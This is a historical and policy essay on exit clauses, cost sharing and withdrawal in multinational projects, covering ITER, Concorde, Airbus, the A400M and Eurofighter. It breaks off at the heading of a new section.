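By the time the partners had to decide about construction, the United States had already cut its annual contribution to the design work from $85 million to $55 million, less than it had promised. Energy Department officials suggested informally that the country could keep paying $55 million a year during construction, about 5 per cent of the cost, and said it would not offer a site. An American steering committee thought that $120 million a year, about a sixth of the construction cost without the site, could bring nearly all the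 benefits of membership if the other partners agreed. But $120 million was more than half of the American fusion budget.

Congress ended American participation in ITER in 1998. A full share would have required either much more money for fusion, which Congress had shown little interest in providing, or severe cuts to research at home, which many American fusion researchers had reason to fear. The other partners had not agreed on a site or committed to building the reactor, so the United States could leave before it owed anything for construction.

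### The smaller machine and the American return

Europe, Japan and Russia continued with ITER and redesigned it at about half the cost. They gave up the aim of ignition, the point at which fusion alone keeps the plasma hot, and designed the machine to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of external heating. CERN's planners had also drawn up a cheaper plan when Britain stayed out of the 300 GeV accelerator. In both cases construction had not started, so the partners could still fit the design to the remaining money. By 1993 the SSC was much harder to scale down because it already had miles of tunnel in Texas.

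In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin the ITER negotiations. The timing does not show whether the smaller design or a change in Washington brought the country back, because the partners completed that design in 2001, the year Bush took office. Republicans controlled the House in both 1998 and 2003, so if politics made the difference, the important change was probably in the White House.

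The price is a more convincing explanation. In 1998 the Energy Department offered to pay 5 per cent of the cost of a $10 billion machine, or about $500 million. At half the price, the same sum would have covered 10 per cent, and the United States eventually accepted a share of about 9 per cent. It therefore returned for roughly the amount its officials had offered before it left, but as an ordinary partner rather than a minor one. A president still had to decide that fusion was worth the money, and Congress had to agree.

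Congress set conditions that show it was still worried about the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the Energy Policy Act of 2005 required any agreement to define the American contribution clearly and to protect the United States from overruns on components made by other members. The agreement also had to ensure that American industry made a share of the high-technology components at least as large as the country's share of the cost.

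### The 2006 agreement

China, India and South Korea had also joined by the time the partners signed the ITER agreement in November 2006. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community, hosts the project and pays nearly half of the construction cost. The other six members pay about 9 per cent each. The American share rises to 13 per cent when the machine operates.

ITER members supply most of their contributions in kind. The treaty text, attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), refers to a separate document of value estimates. A member that delivers a component receives credit for the value agreed in advance, whatever the component costs to make. If an American magnet costs twice as much as expected, the United States pays the difference and gets no extra credit. This suited Congress, which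 did not want to pay for other members' mistakes, and it gives each member a reason to control its own costs.

Every member can veto the total budget and changes to the cost shares. A member with a 9 per cent share can block an increase in the total budget, although it cannot stop its own components from becoming more expensive. For many other decisions, the members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights based on their contributions.

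As the host, Euratom cannot withdraw during the life of the agreement, and France's obligations last even longer. When ITER shuts down, France takes over the radioactive facility and a fund that the members build up during operation. After that, the ITER Organization has no liability unless it agrees otherwise, so France would probably have to pay any shortfall in the fund.

What a member still owes for construction after it withdraws is mostly hardware, so the obligation may be less useful to the remaining members than it sounds. The agreement has no rule for requiring cash in place of an undelivered magnet, or for deciding whether a former member must pay part of an overrun discovered after it leaves.

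### Who pays for delay

In-kind supply protects members from one another's manufacturing costs but not from one another's delays. ITER's vacuum chamber sits inside its magnets, so a late section of the chamber can delay the installation of magnets that another member delivered on time. Meanwhile, the ITER Organization has to keep paying its staff and maintaining the site, and the other members have to keep their teams together.

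Suppose a year's delay costs ITER $400 million, the Energy Department's figure for the SSC. If the members share this in proportion to their contributions, a member with a 9 per cent share that causes the delay pays $36 million, and the others pay $364 million. The late member also pays any increase in the cost of its own component. But if it postpones the work to save money this year, it keeps the whole saving while the other members pay most of the shared cost.

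The United States has repeatedly had this incentive, because Congress sets its contribution every year. In December 2007, two months after the agreement came into force, Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for ITER. The United States remained a member with full voting rights. The agreement sets no penalty for paying late, so a government can defect this way without using the withdrawal article. American funding later recovered, and for 2024 Congress provided $240 million, about 30 per cent of the Energy Department's fusion science budget.

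ITER's members first expected to finish construction in 2016 at a cost of about $10 billion, adjusted for inflation. In 2016 they moved the end of construction to 2025 and full operation to 2035, and added $5.2 billion to the cost. In July 2024 the ITER Organization announced that full operation would not begin until 2039 and that the project would cost another $5.2 billion. Late components caused only part of the delays and extra costs. For instance, the ITER Organization decided to line the chamber with tungsten instead of beryllium, which erodes more easily and is toxic to workers, and this change alone may cost about $1 billion.

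ITER's total cost is now about $20 billion. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1995 and 2024, so this is close to the cost when the United States left, which was $10 billion in 1995 dollars, but the current total is for a smaller machine.

Even this figure may be too low, because no single member pays the full cost. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States contributed more than $2.9 billion between 2007 and 2023, which it describes as about 9 per cent of the total international cost. That would put the total above $30 billion. The two figures probably count different things, since the value agreed for a component can be much less than what a member spends to make it. Nine per cent of the original $10 billion would be $900 million, and the United States has already contributed more than three times that amount.

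### ITER's position in 2026

The ITER agreement came into force on 24 October 2007, so the ten-year ban on withdrawal ended in October 2017, years before the members expected to finish construction. All seven members have remained, including Russia. A member that gives notice in 2026 will leave at the end of 2027.

Under ITER's withdrawal article, a member that leaves owes a share of the decommissioning costs only if it leaves during operation. Leaving earlier is therefore cheaper, and each delay in starting the machine extends the period in which a member can do so. The United States expects to finish its hardware in December 2035 and will then have little left to pay for construction. If operation has not begun by then, it could leave and avoid both the decommissioning costs and its 13 per cent share of the running costs.

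The alternatives to ITER have also improved. At least 45 companies are trying to develop commercial fusion, 25 of them in the United States, and 70 per cent of those that responded to an industry survey expected fusion to supply electricity to a grid by the end of 2035. These companies have reason to be optimistic because they depend on investors, and they disagree about whether a plant would be commercially viable by that date. But if even one supplies electricity by then, it will have shown that fusion can do so before ITER reaches full operation. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider what options the United States would have if ITER were delayed again.

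A member may be able to end its commitment without withdrawing. The ITER agreement lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the machine down, unless the members and France agree on a shorter period. On the current schedule, ITER would begin full operation in 2039, about two years after the shutdown phase is due to start. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but only by a unanimous decision made by October 2036. Any member, including one that has paid its construction contribution in full, could refuse or demand a concession in return for its vote.

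## Concorde: a treaty without an exit clause

In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to develop and build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. None of its seven short articles allowed either government to leave. The founders of ITER and CERN barred withdrawal for the first ten and seven years respectively, but the Concorde treaty set no date after which a partner could give notice. Within two years Britain tried to withdraw and failed, and it spent most of the next decade looking for another way out.

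### The agreement

The two governments agreed to share the work, their spending and the proceeds of sales equally, measuring each country's share by what it spent on work done on its own territory. Under agreements between the firms, Sud Aviation of France took 60 per cent of the airframe work and the British Aircraft Corporation 40 per cent. Bristol Siddeley took 60 per cent of the engine work and the French firm SNECMA 40 per cent.

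In his legal analysis of the treaty, *La coopération aéronautique franco-britannique*, Touscoz (1965) found no procedure for revising it beyond small adjustments to the division of work, no right of unilateral withdrawal, no penalties and no provision for a court. The governments could not agree on what equal sharing "as strictly as possible" meant. The British wanted exact figures, if necessary from special accounts, while the French accepted whatever precision the firms' ordinary accounts allowed.

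The treaty also committed Britain and France to each pay half of whatever Concorde cost, with no limit on spending. The British cabinet expected development to cost the two countries £150 million, give or take at least £20 million, and its advisers thought the cost more likely to rise than fall. CERN's Council, by contrast, can cap spending on a programme for as long as its members are committed to it.

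### Who wanted no way out

Most of what historians know about the missing clause comes from participants' recollections. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) includes cabinet papers and a 1998 discussion among people who had worked on the project. One of them, Christopher Benjamin, had worked in the offices of three successive aviation ministers and knew of no cabinet minute that explained the omission. He had once asked about it to Peter Thorneycroft, the minister responsible for most of the negotiation, who replied that nobody could begin something so large with the French on the assumption that they were going to stop.

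Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard a less trusting explanation. When her colleagues pointed out that it was extraordinary for a bilateral treaty to have no termination clause, they were told that the omission was deliberate, because the French usually backed out. Denza was not involved, so her evidence is second-hand. But the worry was reasonable. In December 1963 a spokesman for the parliamentary committee that monitored spending warned the Commons that Britain's whole contribution would be wasted if France abandoned the project.

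Some British ministers may also have wanted to bind their successors. Aubrey Jones, who proposed a joint airliner to the French in 1959, said he had grown tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought it would find a shared one harder to cancel. Julian Amery signed the treaty, and Peter Jay, who chaired the discussion, had heard a story that Amery later boasted of having made it impossible for any future government to leave. Benjamin thought Amery exaggerated his part.

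Britain was in a weak position to insist on an exit clause even if it had wanted one. Johnman and Lynch's *The Road to Concorde* (2002) argues that Britain needed French cooperation because the United States was unwilling to build a supersonic airliner with Britain and because Britain had decided in 1961 to apply to join the European Economic Community (EEC). France also had a reason to cooperate, since Britain's Bristol Siddeley was well ahead of France's SNECMA in powerful engines. *A treaty too far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) concludes that political and technological motives outweighed economic ones on both sides. The British cabinet committee that studied the project had reported that normal expectations of an economic return could not justify it.

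### The attempt to leave

The Conservatives who had signed the treaty were the first to have doubts. By May 1964 the official cost estimate had nearly doubled. In June the cabinet decided that withdrawal was not politically practicable for the time being and planned another review for later in the year. The Conservatives lost the October election before the review could take place.

The new Labour government inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cut expensive projects. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, learned on his third day in office that senior colleagues had in effect decided to cancel Concorde without consulting him or the French. He asked the cabinet to reconsider and failed, though by his own account he softened the wording. On 26 October the government announced that it had told France it wished "to re-examine urgently" the project.

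Jenkins flew to Paris within days. The French government postponed the next meeting of the project's directors indefinitely, but work in the factories continued. On 7 November Harold Wilson, the prime minister, wrote to ask for a revision of the agreement. In the middle of the month Jenkins gave his colleagues five options:

- break the treaty
- replace the aircraft with a £3 million research programme
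- build only two prototypes
- bring in Germany and Italy
- propose a joint aircraft to the United States

All but the first needed French consent. The British hoped France would make a counter-proposal, but France declined to negotiate. Touscoz considered the refusal skilful, because Britain had no legal argument for a revision and now had to choose between breaking the treaty and carrying it out.

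The government's law officers advised that Britain would lose if France sued at the International Court of Justice. Denza had researched the likely damages and found that Britain would have to compensate France for the losses caused by its withdrawal. The French could finish the aircraft and take all the credit while Britain still paid half the bill. Jenkins remembered a figure of £200 million. That seems high for 1964, when the whole project was supposed to cost about £300 million. He may have been remembering a later estimate, because the same sum appears in cabinet minutes from 1968.

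By 7 January 1965 the British government was willing to build the prototypes but did not want to commit to production. Four days later Jenkins met his French counterpart in secret. On 20 January Jenkins told the Commons that the government still had doubts about the economics but would stand by its treaty obligations. Neither government announced any French concession.

France might never have sued. Jenkins later received hints, which he called high-level but unverifiable, that the January note was France's last attempt and that the French would have accepted cancellation if Britain had persisted. M. J. Michell, who joined the British Concorde staff in 1969, believed from later conversations that French government lawyers had expected to lose. Handel Davies, who had gone to Paris with Jenkins, spoke to a senior French official at the time and was sure that the officials meant to go to court,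 though he could not speak for their ministers.

### Trying again as the bill rose

Owen and the documents he reprinted give most of the later estimates. These estimates are in the prices of the time, so inflation accounts for some of the increase.

| Date | Estimated development cost, both countries |
|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million |
| May 1964 | nearly double the first estimate |
| June 1966 | about £500 million |
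| July 1967 | £550–600 million |
| Final cost, as a British project official recalled it | £1,100 million |

Concorde entered service in 1976. *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019), a British government history, puts the cost at over £1.3 billion, while Owen quotes a participant who put it at over £1.7 billion. These totals probably include different amounts of production and later support. Owen puts the cost to British taxpayers at about £880 million.

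Sunk costs usually favour finishing a project, but they gave Britain little reason to continue with Concorde because the estimated cost rose faster than the spending. By June 1966 Britain had spent about £40 million and expected to spend another £210 million, more than twice its entire share under the 1962 estimate. It hoped to recover at most £35 million from sales.

But the damages Britain feared rose too, because a court would base them on what France had to spend to finish alone. If Britain left with £210 million still to pay and a court made it compensate France in full, Britain would save nothing. Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, told Wilson that leaving could cost nearly as much as staying.

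The cabinet came close to leaving Concorde in January 1968. Ministers estimated that cancellation would save about £200 million, but that Britain would owe £50 million to its own firms and perhaps £200 million to France. Britain would be £150 million better off if France did not sue or lost its case, and £50 million worse off if France won full damages. Leaving therefore made financial sense if the chance of France winning was below 75 per cent. The attorney general could find no legal ground for leaving, so he presumably thought the chance was higher. Some ministers still wanted to cancel, partly because Britain would save money at once and probably not have to pay damages for three years. Others objected that this amounted to a forced loan from the French.

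Tony Benn, the minister of technology, suggested waiting until 1969. Waiting would cost Britain another £100 million, but it might then be able to leave without paying damages if too few airlines had ordered the aircraft. International law allows a state to end a treaty when circumstances essential to it have fundamentally changed, and Benn wanted France to agree in advance to a minimum number of firm orders as the test. Later in 1968 he and the French transport minister, Jean Chamant, agreed terms that in effect defined such a change, and so began to negotiate the exit clause that the two governments had left out of the 1962 treaty.

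### The decision of 1974

Pan American dropped its Concorde reservations in January 1973, and the market outside Britain and France collapsed. By early 1974 a committee of British and French officials had concluded that circumstances had fundamentally changed and that the aircraft was commercially unviable. Edward Heath's Conservative government was ready to cancel if France agreed.

Labour returned to power in March, and Benn, now industry secretary, published the costs of five options, including immediate cancellation. In July Wilson and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to finish the 16 production aircraft already authorised and to build no more. Ken Binning, who directed the British side of the project, recalled that they settled it in 15 minutes as a matter of honour.

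British officials still thought France would probably sue if Britain left alone, but the committee's finding had given the two governments a respectable way to stop together. They had other reasons to continue. Henri Perrier, a French flight-test engineer, thought more than 90 per cent of the French public opposed cancellation. Benn represented Bristol, where much of the British work took place, and unions there reminded him that his job depended on them. The national airlines of Britain and France were the only buyers, and in 1979 the British government let British Airways write off what it had paid.

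### Was it the treaty or diplomacy?

Labour's treatment of other aircraft suggests that the treaty mattered. Between February and April 1965 it cancelled three British military aircraft, including the TSR-2 bomber, whose engine Concorde was going to share. No foreign government could sue over these. But the treaty may not be the only reason Concorde survived. Jenkins thought that cancelling it as well would have done too much damage to the aircraft industry, and union pressure may also have counted. In December 1964 French and British unions jointly demanded that the project continue unchanged, and Touscoz, writing before the cabinet papers were public, judged their influence important and perhaps decisive.

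Michell gave more weight to Europe. He recalled that critical moments for Concorde kept coinciding with critical moments in Britain's attempts to join the EEC, and that ministers always wanted to look like good Europeans. Labour certainly wanted to work with France. Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation* reports that Labour proposed further joint aircraft production in February 1965, just after its retreat.

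The dates suggest that Britain's hope of joining the EEC explains why it signed the treaty better than why it failed to leave. Britain was negotiating to join when it signed in November 1962. When Labour tried to withdraw from Concorde two years later, President Charles de Gaulle had already vetoed that application, and Britain did not apply again until 1967. Jenkins, who called himself the most pro-European member of the government, did not think Europe had much influence on the cabinet's decision. By January 1968 de Gaulle had vetoed the second application as well, and Trend had already remarked that carrying on with Concorde had done nothing to soften French opposition. British diplomats still warned that most of the other EEC governments would react badly to withdrawal, but only the legal advice put a figure on what leaving would cost. Hopes of joining can't explain why Britain stayed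 in the project in 1974, because it was by then a member of the EEC.

### Binding partners with no exit

The best argument for a treaty without an exit clause is that each partner needed protection against the other's withdrawal. Factories in the two countries made different parts, so neither could finish quickly if the other stopped. Touscoz thought France could not have continued alone in 1964. If Britain had been free to leave then, French taxpayers would have lost two years' spending because of an election in another country, and a French government that foresaw this might have refused to begin.

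The treaty also made it hard for the two governments to cancel Concorde by agreement, although they were always free to do so. Trend suspected in both 1966 and 1967 that the French would be glad to abandon Concorde if they could blame Britain. Jenkins believed France already had serious doubts in 1964 and that a confidential approach could almost certainly have produced a "quiet funeral". If they were right, each government may have been waiting for the other to take the blame. Keeping an unwilling partner in the project also caused problems. Ministers reconsidered it every three to six months, which Benjamin thought may have delayed the aircraft, and Jenkins thought Britain's reluctance sent work to France.

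In 1973 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines British government spending, identified the lack of break points as one of two main obstacles to controlling the cost. Trend had already recommended that future agreements include a cost ceiling, above which the partners could reconsider. If the Concorde treaty had set one at 150 per cent of the first estimate, the project would have passed it by May 1964, before either country had begun to build a prototype. A ceiling would have protected each partner from the other's change of mind while costs stayed below it, and let either propose stopping once costs rose above it, without breaking the treaty. It would have suited an airliner because the partners could check its sales prospects during development. Partners in a collider would have more to lose from the same rule, since they could reach the ceiling years before the machine produced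 any results.

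## Airbus and the A400M: governments that left, returned and renegotiated

The joint aircraft that Britain proposed to France in February 1965 included a short-haul airliner. The governments committed themselves to it in stages, unlike the Concorde partners. In September 1967 Britain, France and West Germany signed a memorandum on the airliner, now called the A300, which would have up to 300 seats. The memorandum covered only the design phase, and the governments had until July 1968 to decide whether to build the aircraft. Britain and France would each do 37.5 per cent of the work and West Germany 25 per cent, according to Airbus' company history, *Trouble and strife*.

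Britain also made a trade with France, as Kingsley-Jones explains in a history of the British stake. Rolls-Royce would supply a new engine, the RB207, and the French firm Sud Aviation would lead the airframe design, with Hawker Siddeley, the British airframe partner, working under it.

### Why Britain left in 1969

In late 1966 the manufacturers forecast a world market of 460 to 660 aircraft and asked governments to pay the launch costs, subsidise production and carry the commercial risk. Britain's aviation ministry did not believe the partners could sell the 300 they needed to break even. Lynch and Johnman found that a government committee supported the design phase only if, among other conditions, launch costs were limited to £130 million and the manufacturers paid about a fifth of development costs.

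The engine kept Britain interested until March 1968, when the American manufacturer Lockheed chose another Rolls-Royce engine, the RB211, for its TriStar airliner. Rolls-Royce then put its effort into the RB211. IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history by a French engineer who helped negotiate the 1969 agreement and later worked for Airbus, includes the recollections of Roger Béteille, the A300's technical director. In May 1968 Rolls-Royce quoted him about $1.54 million for the two RB207s that each A300 needed, nearly as much as the $1.64 million cost of three engines for the TriStar, a larger competitor.

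Béteille had a small team secretly design a smaller aircraft, the A300B, which could use any of three engines already available, two of them American. The new size was closer to what Britain had originally wanted, but France and Germany would not guarantee a British engine. Britain had given up leadership of the airframe in return for an engine contract that it no longer had.

Britain also seemed to have a good alternative to Airbus. The British Aircraft Corporation wanted to build a rival airliner, the BAC 3-11, with two RB211 engines. The technology ministry calculated that supporting the 3-11, with subcontractors in other European countries, would cost the government much less than it expected to spend on Airbus.

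On 25 March 1969 the British cabinet decided not to take part in the A300B. Roy Jenkins, who as aviation minister had proposed the joint airliner, was now chancellor and one of the strongest opponents of funding it. Tony Benn, the technology minister, told the Commons in April that Britain had always set two conditions, a market and a European engine, and that neither had emerged. Hansard (1969) also records him insisting that Britain had "not pulled out".

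Britain stayed in the project for more than a year after de Gaulle's second veto of its EEC membership, so the veto does not explain the timing of the withdrawal well. Lynch and Johnman give more weight to the doubts about sales, the redesign and the engine. *Perfidious Albion?*, an article on the withdrawal, stresses Britain's weak finances and the burden of Concorde more. The two explanations are compatible, since a government short of money has more reason to question a sales forecast.

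The French government also had doubts about the cost, and threatened to stop paying because it could not fund three airliners at once. According to Airbus, the threat ended after Henri Ziegler, the head of Sud Aviation, warned the transport minister that cancellation would put 30,000 people out of work, most of them French.

### The wing maker stays

Germany had prepared for a British departure. In December 1968 its officials asked for parity with France, because they did not want to be the minority partner again. Germany then offered to pay up to half the cost if France paid the same. The two governments signed an agreement on 29 May 1969, after three weeks of real negotiation. De Gaulle had resigned in April, and the negotiators wanted to finish before the French presidential election.

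German money could replace Britain's contribution, but France and Germany had nobody to replace Hawker Siddeley, which had designed the wing. In January 1969, two months before the British cabinet's decision to withdraw, the company agreed terms for continuing as a private participant. In February the German government agreed in principle to help pay for Hawker Siddeley's work.

Accounts of the financing differ. Airbus says that Hawker Siddeley invested £35 million and received a German loan of another £35 million. Lynch and Johnman report that Germany financed 60 per cent of the wing's development in return for a fixed price. In either case, the German government helped pay for work in British factories because it could not get the wing elsewhere. Franz Josef Strauss, the German finance minister, also wanted to protect the aerospace industry in his Bavarian constituency.

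Hawker Siddeley kept the work but lost influence, becoming a subcontractor that could attend board meetings but not vote. Rolls-Royce did worse, because in October 1969 the French government chose an American engine from General Electric. French officials had feared that, with Britain gone, Airbus would have to pay to develop a Rolls-Royce engine as well as the British wings. They also imagined Britain leaving Concorde and spending the savings on the BAC 3-11, which would compete with Airbus.

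The British government abandoned the BAC 3-11, its alternative to the European programme, in December 1970, less than two years after the cabinet's decision. Hawker Siddeley's wing contract was then Britain's main link to the programme.

### How launch aid works

France and Germany paid for the A300B through repayable launch aid, in which a government advances money to its own manufacturer for development and the manufacturer repays it as aircraft sell. For example, a government that advances £100 million and receives £500,000 per aircraft recovers its money after 200 sales, but loses £50 million if only 100 sell.

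The 1969 agreement provided 2,050 million francs, which was meant to cover all of the partners' development costs. The advances were fixed sums, so firms could not simply charge overruns to their governments, as the Concorde firms had in effect been able to do. The governments had to approve the choice of engine and the production contracts, but they stayed out of daily management, and the firms controlled the design and chose the suppliers.

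The agreement still required each country's share of airframe production to be as close as possible to the share of the advances it paid. According to IRSEM, the French negotiators removed a stricter rule that would have balanced work on equipment as well. They feared that Sud Aviation would buy American equipment to keep French suppliers' contracts from counting against its own share.

Each government decides separately whether to give launch aid to each new aircraft, an arrangement much like CERN's separate programmes. According to The Aviation Historian, British support for the A320, a smaller Airbus, depended in the early 1980s on convincing Margaret Thatcher that it would not be "another Concorde". Britain could have refused to fund the A320 without withdrawing from anything. The British partner company would then have had to find the money elsewhere or negotiate a smaller part in the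 programme.

### Britain returns

From 1970 the member firms worked through Airbus Industrie, a partnership that managed the programme and sold the aircraft while the firms kept their own factories. By 1978 Airbus Industrie was planning the A310, which needed a new wing. British Aerospace, formed when Britain nationalised Hawker Siddeley and the British Aircraft Corporation, had to choose between becoming a full member of the partnership and working for Boeing.

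Boeing wanted British Aerospace to make the wings of its new 757, but the company preferred Airbus, where it could share in decisions. Sakade's *Riding Two Horses* shows from cabinet papers that British Aerospace would have been a subcontractor to Boeing with no control over the design, and that the two companies' cost estimates for 400 sets of wings differed by £250 million.

Airbus no longer depended on British wings as it had in 1969. In 1977 Béteille had set up a French and German team in Bremen to design an alternative wing for the A310. He liked to say that the British would join you only if you showed them you could manage without them.

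The British government wanted Rolls-Royce and British Airways to work with Boeing even if British Aerospace joined Airbus. France objected, and demanded that British Airways buy Airbus aircraft as a condition of British Aerospace's entry. British Airways ordered 19 Boeing 757s instead. Laker Airways, a private British airline, ended the dispute by ordering ten A300s, which France reluctantly accepted as a British purchase. When Laker collapsed in 1982, British Aerospace and the French partner, Aérospatiale, lost money because they had guaranteed the financing of its aircraft.

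France also got some assurance about British Airways' future orders, though the sources disagree about how much. IRSEM says the airline promised never to buy an aircraft that competed with the A310. Hansard (1978) records a much weaker statement, that the airline's comparisons showed the A310 would suit it best if it needed more wide-bodied aircraft of about 200 seats. British Airways ordered Boeing 767s in 1987.

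British Aerospace joined on 1 January 1979 with a 20 per cent share. Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus, the German partner, each gave up ten percentage points and kept 37.9 per cent each, while Spain's CASA kept 4.2 per cent. The partners raised the majority needed for major decisions from 75 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The other members together held exactly 80 per cent, so the new rule gave British Aerospace a veto. For a time, the partners kept the old threshold for some decisions about the A300 when it was competing with aircraft that had British engines, presumably because they feared that Britain would use its vote to help Rolls-Royce.

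British Aerospace paid $50 million to join Airbus Industrie, or 20 per cent of the partnership's net assets. It paid none of the $650 million in losses that the partnership had accumulated by the end of 1978, of which a 20 per cent share would have been $130 million. Unlike CERN, Airbus Industrie did not charge latecomers a special contribution, and Britain returned after others had taken most of the early risk.

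As a member, British Aerospace expected to invest £250 million by 1983, and the government gave it £50 million to help. Hansard (1979) records that an opposition MP, during a debate on the £50 million, cited a leaked Treasury memorandum warning that the A310 could lose £110 million. A minister replied that the project had a range of possible outcomes and that British Aerospace thought the risks worth taking.

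Britain lost some of its bargaining power by leaving in 1969. It had been an equal partner with France and came back with about half the French share. Until Britain returned, Airbus also favoured French and German equipment makers over British ones, as Hansard (1978) reports. Lynch and Johnman quote a French study that called the withdrawal "one of the stupidest industrial policy decisions" by any British government. That seems harsh on the figures available in 1979, when a 37.5 per cent share of the accumulated losses would have been about $240 million and Airbus had yet to show that it could make money.

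Britain still had something valuable to offer Airbus in 1978 because Hawker Siddeley had kept making the wings after the British government left. If the firm had left too, another company would already have been making them when British Aerospace asked to join.

### From partnership to company

While Airbus was a partnership, a firm that left could take its factories with it. This changed in January 2001, when Airbus became a single company. EADS, formed from the French, German and Spanish partners, owned 80 per cent of it, and BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor, owned 20 per cent. Moxon and Doyle report that BAE obtained a guarantee that Britain would remain the centre for designing and making wings.

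A member could now leave by selling its shares, as BAE did in 2006. Unions and politicians warned that Britain might lose work on future aircraft, but the 13,000 people at the plants in Bristol and Broughton already worked for Airbus, according to FlightGlobal. The factories stayed in Britain after the sale, and Keiger argues in an opinion column for *The Spectator* that British participation grew.

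The British government could no longer rely on a British shareholder to vote for British factories. It could still offer or refuse launch aid, and Airbus would have found it expensive to move wing production. But refusing aid would have put British jobs at risk, and Airbus would still have owned the factories. Airbus no longer needed to worry that a national partner would leave and take production of an essential part of the aircraft with it.

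### The A400M's fixed price

The A400M is a four-propeller military transport aircraft, also built by Airbus. Here the governments were customers, and they tried to protect themselves from rising costs with a fixed price. Italy and Portugal took part in the planning but dropped out before the 2003 contract. The seven remaining governments (Germany, France, Spain, Britain, Turkey, Belgium and Luxembourg) ordered 180 aircraft for about €20 billion, including development, or roughly €111 million each.

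Launch aid leaves a government with much of the risk that an aircraft will not sell, while a fixed price makes the manufacturer bear the risk of development and production cost overruns. The A400M ran years late, and by 2009 the delay had given the buyers the right to cancel. According to AIN's *A400M understanding reached, EADS declares loss* (2010), the cost overrun could reach 40 per cent, or about €8 billion.

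In March 2010 the buyers agreed in principle to rescue the programme. Airbus Group's *Customer nations and EADS come to principle agreement on A400M* (2010) lists what they conceded:

- They raised the contract price by €2 billion.
- They waived all the damages that EADS owed them for the existing delays.
- They provided another €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export sales.
- They brought forward payments due before delivery, between 2010 and 2014.

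The price increase covered about a quarter of the possible overrun. Adding the €1.5 billion raises the buyers' share to about 44 per cent, excluding the damages they gave up and the benefit to EADS of earlier payment. EADS still had to absorb most of the overrun, and its chief executive said that another €3.6 billion could be at risk if the company did not manage the project better. EADS also claimed €500 million from the engine consortium, which counterclaimed €425 million.

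The seven governments signed the contract amendment in April 2011, more than a year after the agreement in principle. Australian Aviation's *A400M contract amendment signed* (2011) describes the €1.5 billion as effectively a loan, which EADS would repay from exports. It worked much like launch aid, except that the governments provided it after the project had got into trouble. If EADS exported no aircraft, the governments would get nothing back.

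### Why the buyers paid more

The buyers had little to gain from cancelling. The extra €3.5 billion came to about €19 million per aircraft, which raised the average to about €131 million. Even if EADS had refunded everything the governments had already paid, cancelling would have saved them money only if they could buy a suitable replacement, available soon enough, for less than €131 million per aircraft. Without a full refund, the replacement would have had to be cheaper still. The obvious American alternatives were the C-130J, which carries much less, and the C-17, which is considerably larger.

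Cancelling would also have eliminated jobs in the countries buying the aircraft, because the manufacturer and its main engine suppliers were European and several buyers had factories to protect. EADS also owned Airbus, so a heavy loss on the A400M could have weakened the airliner business through which governments expected to recover their launch aid. These buyers therefore had good reasons not to make the seller bear the loss, and a fixed price protects buyers only if they are willing to do that.

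Britain counted its contribution to the export loan as a cost of its A400Ms. The National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2012* (2013) reports that the aircraft's forecast cost to Britain rose by a net £163 million in a year. The loan contribution added £175 million, and small savings elsewhere offset part of it.

Airbus and the governments revised the contracts again in 2019, after the 2010 agreement, and the company then took a charge of €1.2 billion in its accounts for that year. Osborne's *Airbus Pays High Price for A400M Export Assumptions* links the charge to the company's expectations of export sales. Weaker exports also reduced how much of their €1.5 billion the governments could hope to recover.

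## European fighter aircraft: from Eurofighter to the end of the Franco-German fighter

The A400M's buyers had no good alternative aircraft, so they paid more and stayed. France has been in a stronger position in joint European fighter projects, because the French company Dassault Aviation can design and build a complete fighter without partners. France left one such project in 1985. A second ended in 2026, after Dassault and Airbus failed to agree on who would control the design.

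### France's exit in 1985

In the early 1980s Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain discussed building one fighter for all five air forces. France wanted Dassault to lead the design. It also wanted a lighter aircraft than Britain did, partly because the French navy needed to fly it from carriers and partly because a lighter, cheaper fighter would be easier to export. Dassault had sold its Mirage fighters around the world and counted on exporting their successor.

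In August 1985 Britain, West Germany and Italy decided to go ahead without France, and Spain joined them a month later. The five governments had not yet signed a development agreement, so France owed its partners nothing. It also lost little time, because Dassault was already building a demonstrator, the Rafale A, which flew in July 1986. The partners could have compromised on weight, but they could not easily share leadership of the design, and France could keep full control by building its own aircraft.

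### Germany tries to leave the Eurofighter

The four remaining partners divided the work on their aircraft, later named the Eurofighter, according to how many each planned to buy. By the time they agreed on production in the late 1990s, all four had reduced their orders, and they divided the production work in proportion to the new numbers.

| Country | Planned order | Original workshare | Order at production | Share of production |
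|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 | 33% | 232 | 37.4% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 180 | 29.0% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 19.5% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 14.0% |
| Total | 765 | 100% | 620 | 100% |

Germany tried to leave the programme between these two agreements. Volker Rühe, who became defence minister in 1992, wanted a cheaper and lighter fighter that would reuse the Eurofighter's technology. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and reunification was straining the German budget. But the partners, including Germany, had agreed on heavy penalties for any government that left, so leaving would have saved much less than the remaining cost of the programme. In December 1992 the four governments settled on a less expensive version, called the Eurofighter 2000, and Germany stayed in the programme.

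The penalties were probably not the only reason Germany stayed. It had already paid for several years of development, and its aerospace industry depended on the work. Rühe's alternative was also only a proposal, whereas France already had a demonstrator under construction in 1985.

Germany could still buy fewer aircraft, and it cut its order by 28 per cent. Because the partners had tied each country's share of the work to its order, German factories lost some of their work to British ones. This made the cut more damaging to Germany's own industry, but the other partners still had to spread the fixed costs over a shorter production run.

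### The square-root rule

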